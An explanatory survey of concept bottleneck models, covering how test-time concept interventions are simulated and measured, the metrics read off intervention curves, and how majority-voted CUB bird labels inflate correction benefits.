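# Measuring how well concept interventions work in concept-based models

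## Concept bottleneck models and the correction of concepts at test time

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that predicts a label in two steps. It first predicts a list of concepts from an input such as a photograph of a bird. Concepts are attributes that people have names for, like "striped chest" or "white throat". The model then predicts the label, such as the bird's species, from those concepts alone, so a person who spots a wrong concept can overwrite it and have the model recompute the label. Papers on CBMs compare them with a black-box baseline, an ordinary network that predicts the label directly from the image and has no concepts to overwrite. A CBM has to match the accuracy of this baseline.

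*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) named the design and set most of its experimental conventions. Researchers were already using the idea in 2009 to recognise faces and animals from human-named attributes, but end-to-end networks soon became more accurate. Koh and colleagues showed that a developer can convert a modern network with little effort by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a training loss that pulls each unit towards its concept. Training requires examples with both concept labels and a final label, though the model needs only the image at test time.

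The concept encoder g maps an input x to k predicted concepts, ĉ = g(x), and the label predictor f maps those concepts to a predicted label, ŷ = f(ĉ) = f(g(x)). Task accuracy measures how well ŷ matches the true label, and concept accuracy measures how well ĉ matches the concept labels.

### One photograph, one correction

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, built a CBM small enough to follow by hand. It distinguishes Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows using six concepts: warm-colored eyebrow, warm-colored chest, plain sides, crested head, white throat and striped chest. Its g is a fixed image network followed by six small classifiers, one per concept. Its f is a logistic regression, which adds up the weights of the concepts present and turns the sum into a probability.

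They illustrate a correction with a bird whose striped chest g fails to detect, which makes the label wrong. The user changes "striped chest" to present, f runs again on the edited list, and the label comes out right. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the bird is a Savannah sparrow and g detects only a warm-colored eyebrow, with weight −1.0 towards Savannah, and a white throat, with weight +0.5. The sum is −0.5, which a logistic regression turns into a 38% probability of Savannah, so the model answers Le Conte's. If "striped chest" has weight +2.0, the correction raises the sum to 1.5 and the probability to 82%, so the model answers Savannah. If the weight were only +0.3, the sum would rise only to −0.2 and the label would still be wrong. The effect of a correction therefore depends on f as much as on the mistakes g makes.

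During this exchange, the encoder g does not process the photograph again. The other five values stay as g predicted them, including any that are wrong. The model's weights do not change either, so it will repeat its mistake on the next bird of the same kind.

Replacing a predicted concept value at test time and recomputing the label is called an intervention. Koh and colleagues clarify that the user intervenes on a value within the model, not on the actual bird or the patient's knee, so the term does not imply that the concept causes the label. Correcting a "swelling" value can improve a prediction of arthritis severity even if swelling does not cause arthritis, as long as the two are correlated.

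In most experiments, a program rather than a person corrects the concepts, replacing the model's predictions with the dataset's concept labels. This program is an oracle, meaning that it never makes a mistake as judged by those labels. Researchers plot task accuracy or error against the number of concepts corrected, which gives the intervention curve.

### Training the two parts

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training a CBM. The most relevant detail for corrections is the input f receives during training.

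Under independent training, f learns from the true concept labels, while g learns separately to predict those labels from images. At test time, f receives g's predictions instead, which it did not see in training. Under sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, including their errors. Under joint training, both parts learn at once by minimising the task loss plus a constant λ times the concept loss. Here f learns from g's current predictions, and the task loss also updates g, which can shift its concept values in whatever direction helps predict the label. A smaller λ gives the concept loss less weight, and at λ = 0 the model is an ordinary network trained only on the task loss.

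On a benchmark of 200 bird species, before any correction, the independent and sequential models misclassified about 24% of test images, the joint model 19.9% and the ordinary network 17.5%. Joint training closed most of the gap because it let the model adjust the concepts to the task. The ranking may change after correction, because an oracle gives f the true concept values, which f was trained on only under the independent scheme. Anyone comparing a new design with an old one therefore has to check whether both used the same training scheme.

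### What stands for a concept inside the model

A CBM can represent "striped chest" in several ways, and the choice settles what a correction physically writes.

A hard representation is 0 or 1, which a model usually gets by thresholding a predicted probability at 0.5. A soft representation is either the probability itself or the logit, the unbounded score from which the model computes the probability. Correcting a hard value or a probability means replacing it with 1 for present or 0 for absent. There is no natural replacement value for a logit, since a probability of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite logit. Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the logit over the training data for "present" and the 5th for "absent", a choice they call ad hoc.

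An embedding representation replaces the single number with a vector. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known version, the concept embedding model (CEM). For each concept, it computes two vectors from the image, c⁺ for the concept's presence and c⁻ for its absence, and a probability p that the concept is present. It passes the mixture p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻ to f. If the model puts p at 0.1 for a chest that is in fact striped, f receives 0.1·c⁺ + 0.9·c⁻. A correction sets p to 1, so f receives c⁺ alone.

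Both vectors are computed from the image, so the corrected one can still carry other information about that image, whereas a corrected hard value carries only one bit. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also make random corrections during training, so that f learns from both corrected and predicted inputs. A CEM therefore differs from a plain jointly trained CBM in two ways, and either could explain a steeper intervention curve.

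### Leakage, incomplete concept sets and side channels

Leakage is information in a concept's representation beyond the value of that concept. This extra information may be about another concept or about the label. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) expresses the condition for label leakage as I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y), meaning that the model's representation of concept i, Ĉᵢ, carries more information about the label Y, measured as mutual information, than the true concept value Cᵢ does.

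Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digit images and trained a CBM to tell odd digits from even ones using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts are false for every remaining image, so their true values give no information about the task and accuracy should be 50%, but the CBM reached 69%. The predicted probability of "is a 4" varies with the shape of the digit even when the digit is never a four, and f had learned to use that variation. Training was sequential, so g was trained on the concepts without using the odd-even labels. An oracle in this experiment would replace each predicted probability with the correct value, 0, and so remove all the information f used to classify the digits.

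A concept set is incomplete when two inputs can agree on every concept and still belong to different classes. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, write this as H(Y | C) > 0, which means some uncertainty about the label remains once all the concepts are known. If f receives only true concept values, an incomplete set limits its accuracy, and no number of corrections can raise that limit.

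An incomplete set of concepts also makes leakage more likely. In a second experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues created a task whose label depends on three concepts and gave a jointly trained CBM only two of them. A network given the true values of those two concepts had an area under the ROC curve of 0.875, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The CBM reached 0.999 because its representations of the two concepts also encoded the missing one.

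A side channel is a path by which input information reaches the label predictor f outside the named concepts, for instance through a few extra units with no assigned meaning. Developers add one to recover the accuracy lost when the concept set is incomplete. Debot and Marra (2025) point out in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* that, in the extreme, f may rely on the side channel alone, in which case correcting a concept does not change the prediction. Koh and colleagues had already seen a subtler problem, which is that the side channel may carry its own version of the concept a user has just corrected.

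Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) recount in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* that early critics of leakage recommended hard concepts with independent training, that this lowered accuracy, and that a later group added a side channel in response. Researchers still disagree about how much leakage matters. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary when the concept set is incomplete, and that it can be harmless to corrections. Verghese and colleagues reply that his conditions do not guarantee harmlessness, and that setting a concept to its true value can still make the prediction worse.

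### The datasets behind the results

Most of the evidence about corrections comes from one collection of bird photographs, CUB. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) assembled it, as described in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, well before anyone spoke of concept bottlenecks. It contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk annotated each photograph with 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options.

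These labels are rough. According to Koh and colleagues, each came from a single worker with no expertise in birds, and one worker might mark a belly as red where another called the same species' belly rufous, a reddish brown. They therefore replaced the labels of individual images with one majority-voted set per species, and kept only the attributes that were then present in at least ten species. Later researchers usually mean this reduced version, with 112 concepts, when they refer to CUB. Absolute accuracies also need some care, because Caltech warns on the dataset's page that the test photographs may overlap with ImageNet, which was used to pretrain many image networks, including the one Koh and colleagues started from.

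Two medical datasets will come up repeatedly. The knee x-ray data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI) contain 36,369 observations. Radiologists graded each knee on ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space. *SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) contains 3,230 images of skin disease that dermatologists labelled with 48 clinical terms, 22 of which apply to at least 50 images.

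In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) surveyed 123 papers published since 2020 and found that 72 used CUB. The next most common dataset, a set of animal photographs, appeared in 22, SkinCon in 15 and OAI in 6. Any peculiarity in how researchers prepare CUB's bird labels can therefore affect more than half of these papers. The survey also checked the ten most common datasets for four faults, and CUB has all of them: noisy annotations, missing values, subjective concepts, and no clear practical reason for anyone to correct its concepts.

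In a typical experiment on CUB, an oracle corrects concepts and task accuracy rises. The rise may mean that f combines concepts much as a birdwatcher would. It may also come partly from the training scheme, which can affect how well f handles true concept values, or from information about the species in the voted labels. A person looking at the photograph might not supply the same values as the oracle, and Bogani and colleagues note that studies with real users remain limited.

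## Benchmark simulations with perfect corrections: the curve and the numbers taken from it

Most experiments with an oracle follow a protocol that Koh and colleagues set out in 2020 and that has changed little since. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls it the "standardized protocol", and Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) ran nearly the same steps in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*. The protocol produces an intervention curve, which papers often reduce to a single number to compare models. Which model ranks higher can depend on which number they use.

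### The protocol step by step

The experiment needs a trained model and a test set in which every image has concept labels.

1. A program runs the model on every test image and records the task error. This is the left end of the curve, where no concept has been corrected.
2. The program fixes an order for the concepts.
3. On every test image, it overwrites the model's value for the first concept with the dataset's value.
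4. It runs the label predictor f on the edited lists and records the new error, averaged over the test set.
5. It overwrites the second concept too, keeping the first, and continues until it has replaced all k concepts.

Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, write S for the set of corrected concepts. The edited list c̃ combines the true values c for concepts in S with the predicted values ĉ for the rest, and the new label is f(c̃). Below, A(t) is task accuracy after t corrections, so the curve runs from A(0) to A(k).

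The oracle overwrites a value whether or not it was wrong. The sequential bird model that Koh and colleagues trained gets 3.4% of its concept values wrong, or just under four of the 112 per photograph. Most "corrections" on a bird curve therefore apply to values that were already right, although they may still push a soft value such as 0.9 up to 1.

Koh and colleagues ordered the corrections differently on their two datasets. For the knee x-rays, they corrected each of the ten concepts alone on a held-out validation set and sorted the concepts by how much each correction improved the severity prediction. They used this order for every test x-ray, starting with the most useful concept. They had no held-out validation set for the birds, because they had retrained the final models on the training and validation photographs together. They therefore corrected bird concepts in random order, one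 group of related concepts at a time, and note that many of these corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird in question. The x-ray curve is steeper at the start partly because the most useful concepts were corrected first, so the slopes of the two curves are not comparable.

The protocol also needs a rule for parts of the bird that are hidden in the photograph. Koh and colleagues set every concept about a hidden part to 0, meaning absent, whatever the label for the species. Shin and colleagues tested this rule on photographs where the model had already predicted every concept correctly, so corrections should have changed nothing. Instead, the task error rose with each correction, to more than seven times its starting value. A black tern has black wings even when the photograph hides them, and setting "black wing" to 0 removes evidence that f has learned to use. Shin and colleagues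 advise against the rule. Studies that handle hidden parts differently can produce different curves for the same model.

### The knee x-ray results

The x-ray models predict arthritis severity as a number from 0 to 3, so Koh and colleagues measured their root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. Before any correction, the RMSE was 0.418 for the sequential and joint models, 0.435 for the independent model and 0.441 for the black-box baseline. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the RMSE from above 0.4 to about 0.3, which roughly halves the average squared error. After all ten corrections, the independent model had the lowest error of the three concept-based models, although it had started with the highest.

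Replacing the predicted concept values with the true ones slightly increased the error of one model. Koh and colleagues had trained it jointly, as a control, with λ, the weight on the concept loss, set to 0.01 instead of 1. Its concept units had drifted away from the concepts they were named for, and f had learned to predict from the drifted values, so it could not use the oracle's correct ones. Shin and colleagues later found that corrections also raised the error on the SkinCon skin images, for every model they had trained sequentially or jointly and in every order of correction they tried.

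In a second test, Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer f of their x-ray models with a single linear layer. Task and concept accuracy before correction stayed about the same, yet corrections helped less. In the independent and sequential models, the change left the concept encoder g as it was. Koh and colleagues write that they do not know why corrections helped less.

On the bird dataset, corrections helped every model except the ordinary joint one, which had been the most accurate CBM before correction. When Koh and colleagues gave its f probabilities instead of logits, corrections began to help, but the error before correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. In these experiments, neither task accuracy nor concept accuracy was enough to predict how a model would respond to corrections, so researchers have to run the intervention to find out.

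### What the oracle takes for granted

Koh and colleagues call their bird results "optimistic" for two reasons. First, the simulation assumes that human experts never misidentify a concept and that all birds of a species share the same concept values, as the class-level labels require. Second, it assumes that one question covers a whole group of concepts, so the expert names the wing colour once instead of answering yes or no for each possible colour.

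Two knees with the same severity can have different concept values, so the x-ray labels are not class-level. Two radiologists read the severity grade and joint space narrowing, with a third settling certain disagreements, but only one radiologist read each of the other concepts, which limits those labels. Koh and colleagues take this as a hint that one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but say that showing it would require more careful human studies.

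According to their appendix, radiologists read the concepts other than joint space only for participants who had reached a severity grade of at least 2, on the original scale of 0 to 4, in one knee at some visit. The researchers filled in 0 for everyone else. The oracle therefore sometimes supplies a zero that no radiologist read from the image and that depends on the grade the model has to predict. Even the concepts that radiologists did read are among the signs they use to assign the grade. Some of the fall in error may come from this overlap between the concept labels and the grade.

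An oracle curve is good evidence about how f responds when it receives the dataset's concept labels. For the control model, the curve revealed a fault that a check of starting accuracy could have missed. The curve is not evidence that a person would benefit, because a person has to notice which concept is wrong, judge it correctly and spend time on it, and may already know the label. In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024) concede that a specialist could in principle override the prediction, but argue that the link between concepts and label is often nonlinear and that users may not know it, in which case correcting a concept is easier. This is plausible for bird identification, since most people can see a striped chest and few can name the species, but it is less obvious for a radiologist who grades knees every day.

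A flat curve also needs careful interpretation, because the dataset may be the cause. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that corrections made little difference on two datasets of rendered objects, MPI3D and Shapes3D, for all the designs it compared. The concepts in these datasets are weak predictors of the label, so even a perfect f could gain little accuracy from correcting them.

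### Numbers read off the curve

The intervention gain is the accuracy after t corrections minus the accuracy of the same model before any:

gain = A(t) − A(0)

The gain does not show where the model started, and a model that starts high has little room to improve. *TRACE* (2026) describes a CBM that assesses how brain tumours respond to treatment, tested on five splits of the patients. Its score is macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives each of the four response classes equal weight. On two splits the model started at 0.359 and 0.388, and oracle corrections added 14 and 26 points. On a third it started at 0.696 and stopped improving after two corrections. The starting point does not fully explain the gain, since the two lowest starts were almost equal and one gained nearly twice as much as the other.

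Endpoint accuracy is A(k), the accuracy once the oracle has corrected every concept. In a CBM with hard concepts, f then receives only true concept values. Two models with the same f will therefore have the same endpoint accuracy even if their encoders differ, so it doesn't measure how well a model predicts concepts from images. It also depends heavily on the dataset. Shin and colleagues found that correcting every concept reduced task error to 0% on CUB with class-level concept labels, but left it at around 29% on SkinCon.

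In models that keep image information after a correction, such as the CEM, the endpoint also depends on the test images. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) added noise to test images and corrected all the concepts. The plain CBM reached the same accuracy on noisy images as on clean ones, but the CEM's accuracy was significantly lower on noisy images because its corrected vectors still carried the effect of the noise. Measuring the endpoint only on clean images would miss this drop.

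The same paper proposes a fixed standard for accuracy after correction, which it calls bounded intervenability. For any set S of corrected concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as a Bayes classifier that knows only the values of those concepts, c_S, and the true probability of each label given them:

accuracy after correcting S ≥ E[P(y | c_S)]

Here E denotes an average over the data. A model with both the image and the corrections should do at least as well as the best guess from the corrections alone. Unlike the gain, this standard does not depend on the model's starting accuracy. It is hard to apply in practice because P(y | c_S) is usually unknown and has to be estimated for each set of concepts.

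Many papers average the height of the curve, which they usually call the area under it. Galliamov and colleagues use

AUC = (1/n) · [A(1) + A(2) + … + A(n)]

where n is the number of concept groups. Their sum begins at A(1) and so leaves out the uncorrected model, while other authors may include it. An average also cannot distinguish a curve that rises from one that was high and flat throughout. A model that ignores its concepts entirely but has an accuracy of 85% gets an area of 85.

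Galliamov and colleagues add a "normalized" version, which averages the change from each step to the next:

NAUC = (1/n) · [(A(1) − A(0)) + (A(2) − A(1)) + … + (A(n) − A(n−1))]

Every intermediate term cancels, leaving (A(n) − A(0))/n. Despite its name, the measure is the intervention gain at the endpoint divided by the number of groups, so the shape of the curve has no effect on it. The paper acknowledges the simplification and defends the measure as the average change per added group.

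Their own results show that the two measures can move in opposite directions. They replaced some of the bird concepts with random ones and retested a CBM trained with one of their penalties, which limits how much the concepts encode about the image. With 64 random concepts, its area fell from 65.6 to 30.5, as one would expect, but its normalized value rose from 0.069 to 0.099. Judged by the normalized value alone, the random concepts would seem to have made corrections more useful.

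Another approach is to count corrections. The number needed to halve the error is the smallest t for which

1 − A(t) ≤ (1 − A(0)) / 2

On CUB, Shin and colleagues needed 43 corrections to halve the error when they picked concepts at random, but only 12 when they picked those the model predicted with the least certainty, so the count depends as much on the selection policy as on the model. The target error also depends on where the model starts, since a model with 40% errors has to reach 20%, while one with 20% has to reach 10%. If the concept set is incomplete, the error may never fall by half, which leaves the count undefined.

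Counting the corrections needed to reach a fixed accuracy gives every model the same target. Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, report that a baseline CBM needed 13 corrections per image to go from about 68% to 90% accuracy on CUB. They added a small network that updates the remaining concepts after each correction, so that confirming a white wing can also raise the probability of a white belly. In some cases, this cut the number of corrections needed to reach a target by over 70%. But a model that starts close to the target will need few corrections even if it responds weakly to each one.

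The share of remaining error removed divides the gain by the error the model started with:

share = (A(t) − A(0)) / (1 − A(0))

This partly allows for a high starting accuracy, since a model at 90% can gain at most 10 points and gets the maximum score for gaining all of them. It still omits the accuracy the model reaches. Gains on some images also cancel losses on others, which matters when corrections can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

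*LogicCBMs* (2025) uses a similar-looking measure, the "ratio of intervention successes", which is the fraction of initially misclassified images that become correct. The experiment makes corrections only on those images. In an invented example, a model misclassifies 40 of 100 images, and corrections fix 30 of the 40 but spoil 6 of the 60 that were right. The ratio of successes is 30/40, or 75%. The model now makes 16 errors instead of 40, so the share of error removed is 24/40, or 60%. The ratio is higher because it doesn't count the six spoiled images. Using this measure also requires knowing in advance which predictions are wrong, which a user at test time does not know.

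### Numbers that need more than the curve

Laguna and colleagues define intervenability as the average fall in the model's loss when someone edits its concepts. In the notation used here:

intervenability = E[ L(f(g(x)), y) − L(f(c′), y) ]

L is the task loss, such as cross-entropy, and c′ is the edited list of concept values. The average runs over the test data and over a distribution π, which sets which edits occur and how often. If π picks a random set of concepts and gives them their true values, the formula describes the kind of correction Koh and colleagues made on the bird data. A different π can favour uncertain concepts, and the edits can also come from human participants.

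Cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true label, so this measure also reflects changes that don't affect accuracy. In the sparrow example from the previous section, correcting "striped chest" raised the probability of the right species from 38% to 82%, which lowers the loss by 0.77, from 0.97 to 0.20. With the weaker weight of +0.3, the probability rises only to 45% and the label stays wrong. Accuracy does not change, but the loss still falls by 0.18, which counts as a benefit under intervenability. Whether the user benefits depends on whether they see the probability or only the label.

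An intervenability score means little without its π, because the same model can score high on one set of edits and low on another. The score is the difference between performance before and after the edit, so worse predictions before the edit can also raise it. Laguna and colleagues train networks to be more intervenable and warn that maximising the score alone may reduce predictive performance, so they include the ordinary prediction loss in the training objective.

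Averages over π can also hide harmful steps, because a model can do well on average and at the endpoint even if some orders of correction make it worse along the way. Verghese and colleagues define harm as the loss after correcting a set S minus the loss before any correction, which is the same kind of loss difference with the sign reversed. On a version of CUB with 50 concepts, they followed 512 random orders of correction. They recorded the harm at the endpoint, the worst harm at any intermediate stage, and the fraction of orders that passed through at least one harmful stage. The worst harm they recorded is only the worst among the sampled orders, since 50 concepts allow 2⁵⁰ different sets.

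Skirzyński and colleagues compare the corrected CBM with a black-box baseline, f₀:

Gain = (accuracy of the CBM after correction) − (accuracy of f₀)

Gain with a capital G therefore differs from the intervention gain, which compares a model with itself. It is more relevant to a developer choosing a model, because a CBM that improves by 30 points but still trails an ordinary black-box network is hard to justify on accuracy. Gain also depends heavily on how well the black box was trained. In the x-ray experiment, all three main CBMs had a lower error than the black box before any correction, so part of their advantage did not come from interventions. The comparison also gives the CBM perfect corrections and the black box no help, whereas a team choosing between them would want to know how the same expert performs with each.

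Skirzyński and colleagues correct an example only if they estimate more than a 20% chance that the correction would change the label. Their accuracy with "all" concepts corrected is therefore measured with every concept corrected on the selected examples, while the other examples keep their predicted concept values. It differs from the endpoint accuracy defined above and can be lower.

Their other measure, WorkSaved, is for systems that handle routine cases and pass the rest to a person. The model answers only when its label probability is far enough from 50%, with the threshold set so that its answers meet an accuracy target such as 99%. Coverage is the fraction of cases it answers. The formula then subtracts the human effort:

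WorkSaved = coverage − (average fraction of concepts a person checks per case)

Suppose an office has 100 forms with 20 conditions each. The model decides 60 forms alone. A clerk checks five conditions on each of the other 40, which lets the model decide 20 more, so coverage is 80%. The clerk has made 200 of 2,000 possible checks, or 10%, so WorkSaved is 70%.

The subtraction makes sense only if checking every condition on a form takes as much work as deciding the form by hand. By default, the formula also counts every check as the same amount of work. Skirzyński and colleagues tested this assumption on Sudoku boards by doubling the work counted for checking a 3×3 block. When every concept was verified on the boards the model had left undecided, the plain CBM's WorkSaved fell from 74.5% to 69.9%, while its coverage stayed at 88.5%. The formula leaves out mistakes within the accuracy target,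 although in some offices one wrongly approved form could be worse than having to do many extra checks.

### Two models that swap places

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Oracle corrections raise model A's accuracy from 60% to 90% and model B's from 80% to 92%. A black box trained on the same images scores 85%. A and B each have ten concepts, and both curves are straight lines, so each correction adds 3 percentage points to A's accuracy and 1.2 to B's.

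| Number | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention gain | 30 points | 12 points | A |
| Share of remaining error removed | 75% | 60% | A |
| Corrections needed to halve the error | 7 | 9 | A |
| Endpoint accuracy | 90% | 92% | B |
| Average accuracy over the curve | 75% | 86% | B |
| Gain over the black box | 5 points | 7 points | B |
| Corrections needed to overtake the black box | 9 | 5 | B |

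B is more accurate than A at every number of corrections from zero to ten, so on these curves there is no accuracy-based reason to choose A. A does better in the top three rows because it starts with lower accuracy. A paper proposing A could report those three rows and a paper proposing B the other four, and every figure would be correct.

Making A worse can even improve its figures. Suppose its developer trains a worse encoder, so that A starts at 50%. If A uses hard concepts and the same f, its endpoint stays at 90%, because by then the oracle supplies every concept value. A's intervention gain rises to 40 points and its share of error removed rises to 80%, so dividing by the starting error does not solve the problem.

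The shape of the curves could change which model is better. If A jumped to 90% with the first correction and stayed there, its average over the eleven points would be 87%, just above B's 86%. A user who makes one correction per image would then do better with A, at 90% against 81%, while a user who makes none would still do better with B. The two endpoints and the black-box score are the same in both versions of the example, so these users need the full curve to choose a model.

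## Label audits and relabelling experiments: what majority-voted bird labels do to the result

Every point on an intervention curve depends on the values the oracle writes into the model. On CUB, those values usually come from a majority vote over all the photographs of a species. If most photographs of crows are labelled "black wing", the oracle marks every crow as black-winged, even one whose wings are out of view. Replacing the voted labels with labels recorded for each photograph can eliminate the benefit of corrections.

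Papers use "instance-level" both for labels recorded for each photograph and for corrections made one image at a time, so "per-image labels" is clearer for the first.

### A full list of voted labels identifies the species

Koh and colleagues marked a concept as present for a whole species if more than half of the species' photographs had that label. This assumes that all birds of a species share the same concepts, which they say is mostly true, except when parts are hidden from view or birds differ by sex or age.

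After the vote, all 112 concept values depend only on the species. To find the "true" value for a test photograph, the program has to look up the bird's species, which is the label the model is meant to predict. The values also differ enough between species to tell all 200 apart, since Shin and colleagues found no errors left on CUB after correcting every concept. Correcting every concept therefore in effect gives the model the species, and the label predictor f only has to match each set of values to a species name. Even the first correction narrows down the species, whether or not the photograph gives any evidence for the corrected value.

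Suppose a dataset has one concept, "black wing", and two equally common species. A black wing appears in seven of ten photographs of species A and three of ten photographs of species B. Majority voting labels the concept present in every photograph of A and absent in every photograph of B. After correction, f can predict A when the concept is present and B when it is absent, with 100% accuracy. With per-image labels, the same rule is right for the seven photographs of A with a black wing and the seven of B without one, so its accuracy is 14 out of 20, or 70%.

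No other rule does better. For each possible concept value c, the best f can do is choose the species y that most often goes with it, so

best accuracy after full correction = Σ_c max_y P(y, c)

With per-image labels this gives 0.35 + 0.35 = 70%, and with voted labels 0.5 + 0.5 = 100%.

Suppose the model is 65% accurate before correction in both cases. Its intervention gain on the same photographs is then 35 points with voted labels and 5 points with per-image labels. Voting also removes information about how close the count was. If 51% of A and 49% of B had black wings, accuracy after correction would still be 100% with voted labels, but 51% with per-image labels.

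Majority voting can also remove useful information. If nine of ten photographs of species A and six of ten of species B showed a black wing, both species would be labelled "present" and the concept could no longer separate them. Accuracy after correction would then be 50% with voted labels and 65% with per-image labels. This loss matters little at the end of a CUB intervention curve, where all 112 concepts have been corrected, because together they still distinguish the species.

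*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still uses the 112 majority-voted concepts, along with a reduced version of CUB that keeps 22 of them in seven groups. The reduced list is less complete, but its values still depend only on the species. The paper also uses AwA2, a collection of animal photographs whose 85 attributes describe each species rather than each photograph, so the problem is not confined to birds.

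*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) discards the CUB labels that workers were unsure about before taking the majority vote. It applies the same procedure to ImageNet, a much larger image collection, and keeps 3,545 of 5,305 concepts. Discarding doubtful labels probably makes the vote more accurate, but the voted labels can still identify the class.

### Experiments with and without the vote

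In 2023, Shin and colleagues trained CBMs on CUB with and without majority voting and compared their intervention curves. Corrections reduced the task error with voted labels, but with per-image labels, correcting concepts in random order or starting with the least certain predictions did not reduce it.

They also had the program compare every prediction with its label and correct the largest mistakes first, an order no user could follow. With per-image labels, this did reduce the error, but by less than with voted labels, and the error started to rise again after about ten corrections.

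The two runs differed in more than the vote. For the per-image run, Shin and colleagues gave f two layers instead of one, so that it could learn a more complicated relation, and searched for new training settings. These changes should have helped the per-image model, so they are unlikely to explain why corrections failed. A more serious limitation is that the labels changed in both training and correction. The result could mean that the model learned less from noisy labels, that the oracle supplied less information about the species, or both.

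*Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to separating these explanations. CUB's workers had marked each answer as a guess, probable or definite, and the researchers converted these marks into probabilities. They then corrected CEMs with either the probabilities from the individual photograph or the average for the species. Accuracy after correction was markedly higher with the species averages. To show the difference at its largest, the researchers assumed that a worker's doubt about, say, wing colour applied to every colour on the list.

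Training on the species averages also made the models more accurate when corrections came from individual workers. Averaged labels may therefore be a sensible choice for training even if they are the wrong values for an oracle to supply at test time.

Majority voting mislabels birds that differ from most of their species. Most of CUB's photographs of black terns show black underparts, but some show white ones, and the vote labels them all black. Shin and colleagues found that the model got the species right for the white-bellied birds when it wrongly predicted black underparts, and could get it wrong when the concept value matched the photograph. An oracle reduces the error on these birds only by changing white to black, while a person looking at the photograph would change black to white.

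They show why this matters with a hypothetical model that predicts occupation from photographs and uses race as one of its concepts. If most doctors in the data are white, majority voting labels every doctor white, and the model can then identify an Asian person as a doctor only by recording that person as white.

In the same study, the error after full correction was 0% on CUB and about 29% on SkinCon. This is surprising because the SkinCon task looks far easier. The model only has to tell benign from malignant, while CUB has 200 classes. The SkinCon figure averages the error over the two classes, so guessing would give 50%.

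Dermatologists labelled each SkinCon image separately, so a benign and a malignant lesion can have identical concept lists. But comparing SkinCon with CUB does not isolate the effect of majority voting, because the SkinCon experiment used only 22 concepts, which may leave out signs a dermatologist would need. Either explanation is plausible, since Shin and colleagues found on synthetic data that missing concepts and varied concept values within a class each raise the final error.

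### The 2026 audit of CUB

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared the majority-voted label with the worker's label for every pair of photograph and concept. The two agreed on about 82% of pairs, which means about 20 disagreements per photograph across the 112 concepts. Keeping only the labels that workers had marked as definite raised agreement to only 84% and discarded about 45% of the pairs.

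In 64–65% of the disagreements (about 13 of the 20), the worker had marked the concept as present but the voted label was "absent". In the other seven, the worker had not marked the concept but the voted label was "present".

*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) reports a separate audit with nearly the same overall agreement, 82.5%. For 17 attributes, in the species where the vote had marked them present, the per-image label matched only 57.5% of the time. The overall figure is higher because most concepts are absent from most birds. Shin and colleagues put the share of absent values on CUB at about 80%, so marking every concept absent would agree with the voted labels almost as often as the workers did.

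Saralajew and colleagues then tested how well the workers' labels identify the species without the photographs. They trained a logistic regression, a small neural network and a set of decision trees on the per-image labels of the 112 concepts. The neural network did best, with 37.5% accuracy, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Restricting the input to definite labels lowered accuracy considerably, because it removed more information than noise.

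They also trained a joint CBM and a CEM on each kind of label, using the same 112 concepts each time. The last two rows of the table come from a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the species from the model's concept scores alone.

| | CBM | CEM |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy, voted labels | 72.6% | 76.9% |
| Species accuracy, per-image labels | 58.2% | 67.5% |
| Concept accuracy, voted labels | 94.8% | 94.9% |
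| Concept accuracy, per-image labels | 80.2% | 79.8% |
| Probe on concept scores, voted labels | 69.0% | 69.7% |
| Probe on concept scores, per-image labels | 57.2% | 52.2% |

Changing the labels lowered species accuracy by 14 points for the CBM and 9 for the CEM, before any correction. The CEM's lead therefore grew from about 4 points to 9. The probe results suggest that this lead comes from information outside the concept scores. With per-image labels, the CEM's scores predicted species less accurately than the CBM's, and the probe trained on the CEM's scores fell 15 points short of the CEM's own accuracy. A second probe, trained on the CEM's internal vectors, recovered the missing accuracy.

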